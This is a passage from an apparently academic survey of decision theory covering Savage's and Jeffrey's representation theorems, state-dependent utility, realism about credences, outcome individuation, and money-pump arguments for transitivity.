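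The reasoning fails if the act affects which state occurs. Suppose a smoker assigns utility 100 to a long life and 50 to a short one, with 5 more in either case if she smokes. Smoking is then better in both states. But if her credence in a long life is 0.8 given that she quits and 0.6 given that she smokes, quitting has an expected utility of 90 and smoking only 85. Savage's theory requires states that her acts don't affect, such as the ways her body might react to smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing suitable states requires knowing which ones the agent believes to be independent of her acts, which is a serious difficulty for a theory meant to derive beliefs from preferences. The other well-known objections to P2, which come from Allais's lotteries and Ellsberg's urn, belong to the debate about independence.

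### From bets to numbers

Savage began with comparisons of probability. The agent considers E at least as probable as F if she finds a bet that wins a prize if E occurs at least as good as one that wins the same prize if F occurs. By P4, this comparison doesn't depend on the prize.

These comparisons are complete and transitive because preferences are. Now suppose that G overlaps neither E nor F. A bet on "E or G" and a bet on "F or G" both pay out if G occurs. By P2, we can remove that shared prize without changing the agent's preference, which leaves a bet on E and a bet on F. So "E or G" is at least as probable as "F or G" exactly when E is at least as probable as F.

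This does not yet give numerical probabilities. If John judges only that a good egg is more probable than a rotten one, any probability above 1/2 for a good egg fits. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg even described a ranking of events built from five states that satisfies all of these conditions but agrees with no probability function.

P6 solves both problems by providing finer and finer comparisons. Suppose that John considers all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses equally probable. If he would rather bet on a good egg than on any 921 sequences, but would rather bet on any 922 than on a good egg, then his probability for a good egg is between 921/1,024 (about 0.899) and 922/1,024 (about 0.900). With twenty tosses, the gap is less than one in a million. As the number of tosses grows, the range narrows to a single probability.

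Savage's proof doesn't assume a fair coin. It divides an event into two parts and a remainder, so that either part together with the remainder is at least as probable as the other part. It then moves some of the remainder into the two parts, so that what is left is no more probable than what moved. Repeating this makes the two parts as close to equally probable as we like, but no finite number of steps removes the remainder. Savage removed it by taking infinite unions of events, and admitted that this might seem peculiar, since he required probabilities to add up only over finitely many events. Gaifman and Liu prove that the infinite unions are unnecessary. Their method shrinks the remainders from many divisions at once, and works even if the agent considers only countably many events.

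Once events have probabilities, acts with finitely many outcomes are like lotteries, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method supplies the utilities. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies the postulates ranks acts by expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's construction uses constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. For John, one of these acts produces a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu accept that he can imagine such a miracle, but the theory also requires him to rank that act alongside his real options. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives a more extreme example, in which the agent must rank an act that makes a coin toss decide whether there is a nuclear attack.

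Describing the outcomes in more detail makes this worse. If someone likes lemonade more in hot weather, P3 is plausible only if "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" are different outcomes. But then some act gives them "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough, provided that the agent is not indifferent between them. Suppose that John can receive £10 or nothing whatever the state of the egg, and that these outcomes have utilities of 1 and 0. Suppose also that he is indifferent between receiving a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and receiving £10 if an event of probability 0.45 occurs, with nothing otherwise in either case. If the egg is good with probability 0.9, the omelette has a utility of 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. John never has to consider receiving a good omelette when the egg is rotten. The result covers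 only acts with finitely many outcomes, which Gaifman and Liu consider sufficient for real decisions. It removes the most implausible acts from Savage's theory, though John must still rank many combinations that he will never be offered.

### Fine divisions and small worlds

P6 also requires that the agent distinguish infinitely many events. Someone who has thought only about whether an egg is good or rotten does not satisfy it, but it would be odd to call her irrational for that. We could ask her to consider coin tosses too, but she would then have to form new preferences, and many different ones would fit her old ones. The unique probability would come from the enlarged preferences, so it would not show that her original preferences fixed one.

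The division into states and outcomes raises a similar problem. Savage defined a state as a description that leaves out nothing relevant, but any usable model leaves out a great deal. He called these models small worlds and recognized that they can give the wrong probabilities.

Suppose that an agent considers two parties equally likely to win an election, and we measure her credences by offering bets that pay in shop vouchers. She thinks the shop has a 0.9 chance of staying open if the first party wins and a 0.3 chance if the second does. A voucher is then worth three times as much to her if the first party wins. If our model treats the voucher itself as the outcome, her bets can satisfy every postulate, but the probability we derive for the first party is

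(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

A model that distinguished useful vouchers from worthless ones would give the correct 1/2. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) does not fix the states and outcomes in advance. Instead, agents rank instructions such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM; otherwise buy Google". The paper proves that if an agent's preferences over these instructions satisfy certain axioms, we can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent the agent as maximizing expected utility.

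### When utilities vary with the state

Describing outcomes in more detail does not always help. For instance, money may matter less to someone who is seriously ill. If we include her health in the outcome, we need acts that make her healthy in states where she is ill. If we leave it out, her utility for money may depend on the state, and we can no longer infer her credences from her preferences.

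Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the reason. Suppose that p and u represent an agent's preferences, and that p gives every state a positive probability. Let q be any other probability function that does the same. Then for every state s and outcome x,

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s) × u(x)].

If we treat the quantity in square brackets as the utility of x in state s, q gives every act the same expected utility as p does.

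For example, suppose an agent never cares which of two prizes she gets if E occurs and which she gets if it does not. We would usually conclude that E has probability 1/2, but a probability of 1/3 fits her preferences equally well if we multiply her utilities by 3/2 when E occurs and by 3/4 when it does not, since 1/3 × 3/2 and 2/3 × 3/4 both equal 1/2. Ramsey's ethically neutral coin has the same problem, because her indifference shows that heads has probability 1/2 only if the prizes matter as much to her when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails.

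The second description represents the same preferences, so P3 and P4 cannot rule it out. P3 requires only that she rank the outcomes in the same order in every state, not that the differences between them matter equally in every state. The probability in Savage's theorem is therefore unique only if we also assume that utilities do not depend on the state, and no choice among acts can test that assumption.

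This doesn't affect which acts she should choose, since both descriptions rank them identically. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define or measure credences by preferences alone. Jacques Drèze argued that choices could separate credences from utilities only when the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli disputes that such influence is necessary, and argues that the problem is less severe for some rivals to expected utility theory. Another response is to ask people what they believe, but then the credences no longer come from preferences.

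### Anscombe and Aumann's roulette lotteries

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified Savage's derivation by adding a roulette wheel with known chances. Their acts assign a lottery to each state, such as a 0.6 chance of a holiday if it rains and 0.2 if it does not. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries in each state, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply directly. The axioms imply that an act's value can be calculated by multiplying the chance of each prize c in each state s by a number v(s, c), then adding the results.

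If the worst prize counts as 0 in every state and the best prize for certain counts as 1, then v(s, best) is the agent's credence in s. For example, v(rain, best) = 0.3 if she is indifferent between getting the best prize if it rains and getting it with a 0.3 chance on a roulette wheel, where both gambles give the worst prize otherwise. Suppose a middling prize has values of 0.15 for rain and 0.35 for no rain. Dividing these by the credences 0.3 and 0.7 gives a utility of 0.5 in both states. If the first value were 0.24 instead, the prize would have a utility of 0.8 in rain and 0.5 otherwise. A further axiom rules out such differences between states by requiring her to rank lotteries the same way in every state she considers possible.

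This version works with two states and doesn't need P6, because the wheel provides the fine divisions, but it takes some probabilities as given. It does not solve the problem of state-dependent utility, since the best prize might matter more when it rains than when it doesn't. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, calls the assignment of state-independent utilities "ultimately arbitrary and untestable" and shows that dropping completeness yields a set of functions like v instead of one.

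### Preferences among propositions

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) abandons the division between acts, states and outcomes. The agent has beliefs and preferences about propositions, and an act is a proposition that she can make true. If p₁, …, pₙ are the different ways in which p could be true, the desirability of p is

Des(p) = Des(p₁)P(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ)P(pₙ | p),

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p. In the smoker's case, quitting has a desirability of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90, and smoking has a desirability of 0.6 × 105 + 0.4 × 55 = 85. The formula handles the connection between smoking and lifespan without new states, and the agent has to rank only propositions that she considers possible.

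Jeffrey's theorem, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved, assumes that preferences among these propositions are complete, transitive and continuous. It adds two axioms about propositions that cannot be true together:

- Averaging: if p ≽ q, then p ≽ "p or q" ≽ q.
- Impartiality: suppose that p ~ q, and that some r, incompatible with both and not equally good, makes "p or r" ~ "q or r". Then every such r does.

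Averaging is plausible because "p or q" can be true only if p is true or q is true. It is weaker than P2 and does not require acts and states to be independent.

The Impartiality axiom provides a test of whether p and q are equally probable. Suppose both have desirability 0, while r has desirability 1 and probability 0.2. If p also has probability 0.2, "p or r" has a desirability of 0.5. If q has probability 0.3, "q or r" has a desirability of only 0.4, because r makes up a smaller share of it. So the agent is indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r" only if she considers p and q equally probable, and in that case replacing r with another proposition makes no difference. The axiom is much less obvious without the theory it is meant to support, and Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

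The theorem also requires an atomless algebra of propositions, which means that we can divide every possible proposition into narrower possible ones, for instance by the result of another coin toss. Like P6, this is an assumption about how many possibilities the agent considers. Together the axioms guarantee that her preferences can be represented by a probability function paired with a desirability function, though usually more than one such pair represents them.

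### One ranking, many probabilities

Suppose that a fan considers a win and a loss equally probable, and that they have desirabilities of 1 and −1. Define a second pair of functions by

P′ = P × (0.5 × Des + 1) and Des′ = Des/(0.5 × Des + 1).

In the table, the coin is fair and independent of the match, and the fan does not care how it lands.

| Proposition | P | Des | P′ | Des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
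| Win | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Win or loss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss, or win and heads | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| Loss | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

Both pairs rank these propositions, and every other proposition, in the same order. P′ × Des′ always equals P × Des, so the new desirabilities are still averages of the required kind. They keep the old order because Des′ increases with Des as long as 0.5 × Des + 1 is positive.

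The two probability functions disagree even about which propositions are more probable. A loss is more probable than "win and heads" under P (1/2 against 1/4) but less probable under P′ (1/4 against 3/8). Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, explain that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable, because by Villegas's 1964 theorem, two probability functions that ranked all of these propositions identically would be the same function.

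The probabilities are unique if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. If we replace 0.5 with some other number c, then c × Des + 1 must be positive for every proposition, or some probabilities would be zero or negative. A positive c fails for bad enough propositions, and a negative c fails for good enough ones. Only c = 0 remains, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But an agent with such preferences may be open to the charge of fanaticism, as agents with unbounded utilities are in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

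Richard Bradley obtains uniqueness without unbounded desirabilities by adding conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the match will be cancelled". If the agent's preferences among these also satisfy suitable axioms, her probabilities are unique and her desirabilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. James Joyce instead adds axioms about which propositions she believes to be more probable. He thinks the lack of uniqueness is correct, because reasonable conditions on preferences should not be expected to determine a person's beliefs. Economists who accept only what can be inferred from preferences have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Joyce's version assumes comparative beliefs from the start, so it cannot satisfy these economists or show that rational preferences alone require credences that obey the laws of probability.

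## What the utilities mean and what counts as an outcome

The agent in our earlier example was indifferent between $1 million for certain and a 0.9 chance of $5 million, so her utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million were 0, 0.9 and 1. Whether we can conclude from these numbers that she wants the first million nine times as much as the next four depends on what we take them to describe.

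### Summaries or causes

For a constructivist, the 0.9 is shorthand for her indifference and the other choices that go with it. A realist thinks credences and utilities are psychological states that exist independently of preferences and help cause them. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent defence of realism, describes this as a disagreement about the direction of explanation. A realist can say that the agent may want every extra dollar equally and simply dislike risk. The utility of 0.9 would then predict her choices correctly but misdescribe how much she wants the money.

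A constructivist can get credences and utilities from the theorems without speculating about what goes on in the agent's head. But the constructivist cannot explain a choice by its higher expected utility, since that only restates the preference. A realist can offer such explanations, but needs a further premise to connect the numbers in the theorem with the agent's actual mental states. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes justifying claims about rational belief and desire from measuring beliefs and desires. A realist who already accepts that an agent maximizes expected utility can use a representation theorem to measure the agent's beliefs and desires, but this does not justify the assumption.

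In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2010) show what can go wrong without the further premise. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now believes one plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her endangered, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, so the theorem assigns him his old credences and utilities, which no longer describe him.

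The premise that would exclude this case is that whenever an agent's preferences fit a unique pair of probability and utility functions, those functions describe her real credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise is either unsupported or uninteresting. As an empirical claim, it is unsupported because it concerns agents who satisfy all the axioms, and we have never observed any. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could say they especially like large percentage discounts, but utility would then be "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". If the premise is instead a definition, anyone who has credences and utilities automatically maximizes expected utility, so a norm telling them to do so is unnecessary.

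A constructivist can accept this last point, because she takes the norm to be about preferences, and people can violate the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem is then irrelevant, since the axioms were its premises. But the theorem still shows how much follows from the axioms.

### Beliefs that don't add up

The probability function in Savage's theorem is unique only among probability functions combined with the expected-utility rule. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences also fit belief functions that break the laws of probability, if we combine them with a different rule. One example is b = 9p + 1, where p is the agent's probability function. It assigns 1 to an impossible proposition and 10 to a certain one. When two propositions cannot both be true, the value of "one or the other" is the sum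 of their values minus 1.

To recover her preferences, we change the decision rule to match. For each event E, multiply b(E) by the utility u of what the act yields there, subtract u, and add up the results. Since

b(E) × u − u = (9p(E) + 1) × u − u = 9p(E) × u,

the total is always nine times the expected utility, and it ranks all acts in the same order. Suppose that an agent has a probability of 0.75 for rain, and that a ticket has a utility of 4 if it rains and 2 if it does not. Its expected utility is 3.5. Under the new rule it gets (7.75 × 4 − 4) + (3.25 × 2 − 2) = 31.5, which is 9 × 3.5.

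Other functions work too, each with its own rule:

| Belief function | Rain | No rain | Rain or no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9p + 1 | 7.75 | 3.25 | 10 |
| 10 to the power p | 5.62 | 1.78 | 10 |
| 1/(1 − p) − 2 | 2 | −0.67 | infinite |
| p squared | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 1 |

The fourth function comes from Meacham and Weisberg and violates all the probability axioms. They use it against Christensen, who had tried to replace the premise about real credences with a norm: if you are more confident of one proposition than of another, you should prefer to bet on the first. Christensen thought that only a probability function could satisfy this norm for an agent who obeys the preference axioms. But any function that ranks propositions in the same order as p also satisfies it, so the norm does not require beliefs to be probabilities.

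Alan Hájek asked in 2008 why we should privilege the probabilistic representation over Zynda's. He rejected the suggestion that the two differ only by convention, arguing that probabilism is by definition about functions that obey the probability axioms, and Zynda's 9p + 1 does not. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* objects that the axioms apply to functions, whereas credences are states of a person. If a probability function correctly describes those states, probabilism is compatible with there being another correct description that isn't a probability function. Hájek's reply works only if each set of credences has a single correct numerical description.

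Lengths have no single correct description either. We normally give them numbers that add, so that sticks of 1 and 2 metres laid end to end measure 3 metres. We could instead write 10 to the power of each length, so that the sticks get 10 and 100 and together get their product, 1,000. Neither the sticks nor the laws of physics would change, though we would have to rewrite the laws for the new numbers. By this reasoning, 9p + 1 and 10 to the power p are unusual notations for ordinary credences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly suggests that the rule that credences lie between 0 and 1 may be only a convention. It is hard to see what would be irrational about believing something to degree 7 until someone explains what that would mean.

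Zynda drew a more drastic conclusion. He argued that if we treat the rival functions as descriptions of the same beliefs, only what they have in common can be real, and that seems to be just the order in which they rank propositions. Meacham and Weisberg object that we then couldn't say that someone thinks rain *much* more likely than snow, or that one person is more confident of rain than another. The comparison with length avoids this consequence. Numbers combine differently in the two systems for measuring sticks, but adding metres still corresponds to a real relation between lengths.

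The last row of the table is harder to dismiss as notation. Suppose the agent's credences really are 0.5625 in rain and 0.0625 in no rain, and she takes the square root of each credence before using it to weigh a gamble's better outcome. (With more than two outcomes, she takes the square root of her credence in getting at least a given outcome.) She makes the same choices as someone who has credences of 0.75 and 0.25 and maximizes expected utility. But she is less confident than the other agent in both rain and no rain, and she is optimistic about gambles, while the other agent has no special attitude to risk. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* counts two theories as notational variants only if we can convert each separate factor in one, value by value, into a factor in the other. The representation in the last row adds a factor for attitude to risk, so on its usual interpretation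 it describes a different psychology.

Steele and Stefánsson answer such rivals by inference to the best explanation, which they think favours the expected-utility reading. It is simpler to suppose that an agent has probabilistic credences than that she has non-probabilistic ones and an attitude to risk that exactly compensates for them. This seems a good reason to prefer the expected-utility reading when we know only her preferences, but other evidence could outweigh it. Meacham and Weisberg emphasize that beliefs are connected with fear, perception and memory as well as with choice, so the agent's surprise at the weather, for example, might count in favour of the more complicated hypothesis.

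Realists can also do without these theorems. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* starts with probabilities and utilities and uses dominance to justify a version of the rule to maximize expected value.

### Maurice's holidays

A constructivist can ignore much of this, but she still has to decide what the agent's options are before asking whether preferences among them satisfy the axioms. In an example from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), Maurice's preferences form a cycle, since he would rather stay at home than go to Rome, go to Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home.

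Maurice explains that staying at home would be cowardly if he had turned down the mountains, but not if he had turned down Rome. Write H₁ for staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and H₂ for staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. His preferences are now

H₁ ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H₂,

which is perfectly transitive.

When preferences appear cyclic, it often seems right to describe the outcomes in more detail. Amartya Sen described a guest who takes a large apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the choice is between the two apples. The guest does not seem irrational, because taking the large apple and leaving a friend the small one is a different outcome from taking the large apple and leaving an orange.

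But we can do this every time. If we label each option with the set of alternatives on offer, no option appears in two different choices, so choices can never form a cycle. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. The axioms still require Maurice to rank H₁ against H₂, but he could never face a choice between them, so he can rank them in whatever way keeps his preferences transitive.

### Utilities over complete histories

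The same trick works for whole sequences of choices. Suppose that an agent faces a finite number of choices, and that at every point she might reach there is something she is disposed to do, given everything that has happened so far. A complete history h records every offer, event and choice. Define

u(h) = −(the number of choices in h that differ from what she is disposed to do).

If she acts on her dispositions, every history that might result has a utility of 0, so her expected utility is 0 whatever the probabilities of events outside her control. No plan can do better, because no history has a positive utility, and a plan with any chance of departing from her dispositions has a negative expected utility. Acting on her dispositions is also best from every later point, even after a departure, because it adds no more departures. So whatever she is disposed to do maximizes the expected value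 of some utility function over complete histories.

In the example of the candidate who pays the dean $60 and ends up with her original contract, we can assign a utility of 0 to the history in which she accepts all three trades and −1 to each history in which she refuses one. An agent who ranks lotteries over histories by their average utility satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The axioms alone therefore don't rule out any course of action. Critics have also used this result against some arguments about AI risk.

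The proof does not show that the candidate has this utility function. If she did, she would care only about acting on her dispositions, and would be indifferent to an unexpected pay rise that involved no choice of hers. The function is also useless for prediction, because we have to know what she will do before we can write the function down. But someone who thinks that preferences merely summarize choices cannot easily reject the function by saying that she does not care only about acting on her dispositions.

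### Limits on redescription

Broome considered two remedies. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction, but requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in this way. If looking cowardly is not a rational concern, then H₁ and H₂ are the same outcome under the first remedy, and Maurice must be indifferent between them under the second, so he is irrational either way. If it is a rational concern, his preferences are fine.

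Both remedies rule out some preferences because of their content. That conflicts with moderate Humeanism, the view that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) concludes that a moderate Humean must either accept every pattern of preferences between options people can actually choose between, or give up Humeanism.

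Gustafsson needs a similar limit to defend money pumps. Without one, the candidate could refuse the dean's third trade by saying that she prefers the full professorship less $60 to what she holds, but not "the full professorship less $60, when I could have kept it for free". Gustafsson's principle treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. He argues that rationality requires indifference to whether a better option was once available.

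This judgment is much weaker than a theory of what is worth wanting, and it leaves the candidate free to care about money or prestige as she likes, but it is still a judgment about what she may care about. Many people mind having wasted an opportunity, and whether they may do so also affects whether regret can excuse Allais's choices. A money-pump argument that relies on this principle therefore cannot quite show, as it was supposed to, that cyclic preferences are irrational without judging any single preference by its content.

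James Dreier tried to set a limit that a moderate Humean could accept, by asking what Maurice himself cares about. Maurice passes this test if he would prefer H₁ to mountaineering in an imaginary choice between them, because that preference would show that turning down the mountains is what bothers him. If he had never noticed the cycle, or didn't care how his options were related, he would be irrational.

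Mamou (2018) raises an objection in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* using the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing more than staying at home, and loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. She would still rather ski than stay at home when the alternative is Rome, so she fails the test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could test every such comparison, but Mamou thinks it is implausible to require agents to work through so many impossible choices before settling what their options are.

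Mamou answers that decision theory takes the description of a choice as given and assumes that it includes everything relevant to the agent. Once the description is fixed, transitivity does constrain preferences. If Maurice's options are just Rome, the mountains and home, his cycle violates it. According to Mamou, decision theory lacks a separate theory of which descriptions are correct.

A modeller's purpose can also determine how outcomes are described. A travel agent who wants to forecast bookings may need only three destinations, while a friend who wants to understand Maurice needs to know about his fear of looking cowardly. Neither has to decide what is worth wanting. But Maurice's preferences are then coherent only in the friend's model, and the travel agent's model doesn't show that Maurice himself is irrational. To call him irrational, we need to know which differences between outcomes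 matter to him.

A realist about desire can say that this is a fact about Maurice, whether or not his choices reveal it. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that we should judge an agent's choices by her basic desires for features of outcomes, not by her preferences among complete outcomes. Distinguishing H₁ from H₂ would then be justified if Maurice wants to avoid looking cowardly, but not otherwise. This avoids any claim about what Maurice ought to want, but it weakens the case for the axioms. Thoma concludes that by this standard the core requirements of decision theory, including transitivity, apply only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations.

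## Transitivity: money pumps and spectrum arguments

Preferences can form a cycle for ordinary reasons. In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone cannot taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Preferences can also form a cycle when someone compares three jobs on pay, prestige and location, and prefers one job to another whenever it is better in two of the three respects.

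### Pumps that work despite foresight

The dean can exploit a myopic candidate with these three trades, but a candidate with foresight stops after the first. A money pump needs only one payment, so suppose that the dean charges $20 for the last trade, from B back to A, and nothing for the others. Let A− be A with $20 less.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that works even against an agent who uses backward induction. The dean now repeats any offer that the candidate refuses, making at most three offers in total. The candidate would accept any final offer, since it gives her something she prefers to what she holds.

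- Suppose she accepted the first offer and holds C. If she now accepts B, she will go on to take A−. If she refuses, the dean will offer B again and she will take it. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts.
- Suppose she refused the first offer and still holds A. Accepting C now leads to B, and refusing leads to C, so she accepts and ends up with B.

At the first offer, then, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. She accepts, and pays for what she already had.

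This reasoning depends on what she predicts she would do after a mistake. Suppose she believes that if she accepted the first offer, she would foolishly refuse the next two and be left with C. Refusing the first offer leads to B, which she prefers to C, so she refuses and avoids the pump. Her beliefs are consistent, because she expects to choose foolishly only after an acceptance that she already considers irrational. It is hard to see why rationality would require her to trust herself after such a mistake.

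Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, solve this problem by putting the payment first. The candidate holds A and knows in advance what the dean will do:

1. He offers to end the bargaining for $20, which would leave her with A−.
2. If she refuses, he offers to replace A with B for free.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to replace A with C for free.

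Accepting any offer ends the bargaining, and if she refuses all three she keeps A. She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept the second offer too. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts the first offer and pays $20, although she could have kept A without paying by refusing all three.

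In this Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the bargaining. We therefore need to assume only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to stay rational, as long as she has made no irrational choice. We need no assumption about what she would do after one. Suppose she could rationally refuse the first two offers. Then at the second offer she would have expected to take C at the third. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer was irrational after all. Now suppose she could rationally refuse the first offer. She would still be rational at the second, so she would take B, and she would have foreseen this at the start. But she prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer was irrational too.

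The same design works for longer cycles, with one free offer for each additional option. It can also produce a loss of any size. If she keeps each preference in the cycle even when the preferred option costs one cent more, a series of about 100 million offers, each a cent cheaper than the last, leads her to pay over $1 million at the first offer.

### Testing the premises

One premise is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. A critic can reply that the candidate could not have kept A, because at the first offer she cannot make her later self refuse B, so paying $20 is the best she can do. Gustafsson accepts that the payment is reasonable given her preferences, but blames the preferences because they prevent her from keeping A.

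Brian Hedden has compared such an agent to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can both be rational and still end up with a result worse for both than one they could have reached together. Gustafsson answers that those players want different things, whereas the candidate has the same preferences at every offer and knows what she has already done. This is a real difference, but it doesn't prove the premise. Rabinowicz himself questioned whether exploitability proves irrationality, by comparing cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, roughly the principle that one's present credences should match the credences one expects to have later.

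Gustafsson counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality. A stronger premise, that it is irrational to end up with anything worse than one could have had, would make pumps easier to build, but it would also condemn people whose preferences are perfectly orderly. Suppose a dean makes someone an endless series of offers, each raising her salary by a dollar, but she must return all the money and pay a fee if she accepts every offer. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping one offer later. Gustafsson also argues that foresight never requires an agent to accept the whole endless series.

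The argument also assumes decision-tree separability. A resolute candidate could keep A by planning to refuse all three offers and sticking to the plan, so the argument needs a defence of separability, which belongs to the debate about independence. Arif Ahmed has proposed a less demanding policy, called self-regulation, on which an agent avoids, if possible, any choice that might lead to a result she would not have picked from all the options at once. The candidate would never pick A− when A is also an option, so she refuses the first offer and takes B at the second.

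Gustafsson designed another pump for agents who follow this policy. The candidate holds a gamble that gives her A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. The dean offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses, he will wait until the gamble is settled and then offer to swap her prize for the contract she prefers to it, for two such fees. She would accept the swap whichever contract she had won. Refusing would therefore leave her with an equal chance of each contract, minus two fees. She would never pick either result over the gamble without a fee, so self-regulation excludes neither option, and she pays one fee rather than two.

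The pump also works only if the candidate will pay something for whatever she strictly prefers. If the smallest coin is too large a payment, the dean can charge her a small chance of losing one. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that arbitrarily small payments need not exist, and that a lottery requires a physical process that produces the right probability. Someone whose preferences were weaker than any payment available in the actual world would be safe there. But Gustafsson's argument concerns all possible situations, so the objection succeeds only if a small enough payment is impossible. The objection also doesn't protect the candidate, because her contracts differ by $500 and a rank.

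### Can one choice expose a cycle?

In 2013 Gustafsson argued that the sequence of trades is unnecessary. The dean could offer all three contracts at once. Whichever one the candidate took, she would prefer another, and choosing against one's own preference is irrational.

Levy objects in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that preferences between pairs need not determine what someone prefers when all three options are available. For example, Broome's Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, but he might happily choose Rome if mountaineering were also an option, since going to Rome would not make him look cowardly.

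In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper (2014) argues that a single choice cannot involve a cycle. If choices reveal preferences, the candidate most prefers whatever she takes, and only several choices could reveal a cycle. This argument is weaker than Levy's because it depends on a view of preference that most philosophers reject. Someone who judges that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A seems to have cyclic preferences before she chooses anything.

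Levy's objection is a good reason not to rely on the single choice. It has less force against the later Upfront Money Pump, where an agent with foresight only has to compare two results at each decision.

### Intransitivity without a cycle

Suppose the coffee drinker cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. She violates transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work against her, because she is indifferent and so free to refuse offers that the candidate would have to accept.

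Gustafsson's first solution is to turn the indifferences into strict preferences by souring some of the options. If she also prefers to save money, she will prefer:

- one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, since they taste the same;
- two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents, for the same reason;
- three lumps for two cents to one lump for free, if the extra sweetness is worth more than two cents to her.

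These preferences form a strict cycle, and the Upfront Money Pump works again. The method assumes that when someone is indifferent between two options, adding a small cost to one makes her prefer the other. This assumption is a special case of transitivity, so a critic might say the argument begs the question. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the trip to Boston costs $1. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and that a money pump against gaps would also work against it. For the coffee drinker, the assumption is hard to deny, because the two cups taste exactly alike to her and one is cheaper.

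His second solution creates the cycle without payments. A wheel stops on red, blue or green, and the colour determines which coffee she gets.

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| G₂ | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| G₃ | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

If the wheel stops on red, G₁ gives her a cup she prefers to the one from G₂. Otherwise, she likes the two cups equally. A dominance principle then requires her to prefer G₁ to G₂. For the same reason, she must prefer G₂ to G₃ because she prefers its cup on green, and G₃ to G₁ because she prefers its cup on blue. Her strict preferences therefore form a cycle.

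Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that this use of dominance works only if she gives every colour a positive probability, but her credences are up to her. If she is certain that the wheel will not stop on red, the principle no longer requires her to prefer G₁ to G₂, and the cycle disappears.

Mongin's deeper objection is that her preferences may depend on which event occurs. In his example, a climber will choose next year among Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso. He will find all three equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he is in poor shape. He will have intransitive preferences like the coffee drinker's only if he is in fair shape. No set of bets on his fitness produces a cycle, because he has a strict preference in only one of the three events.

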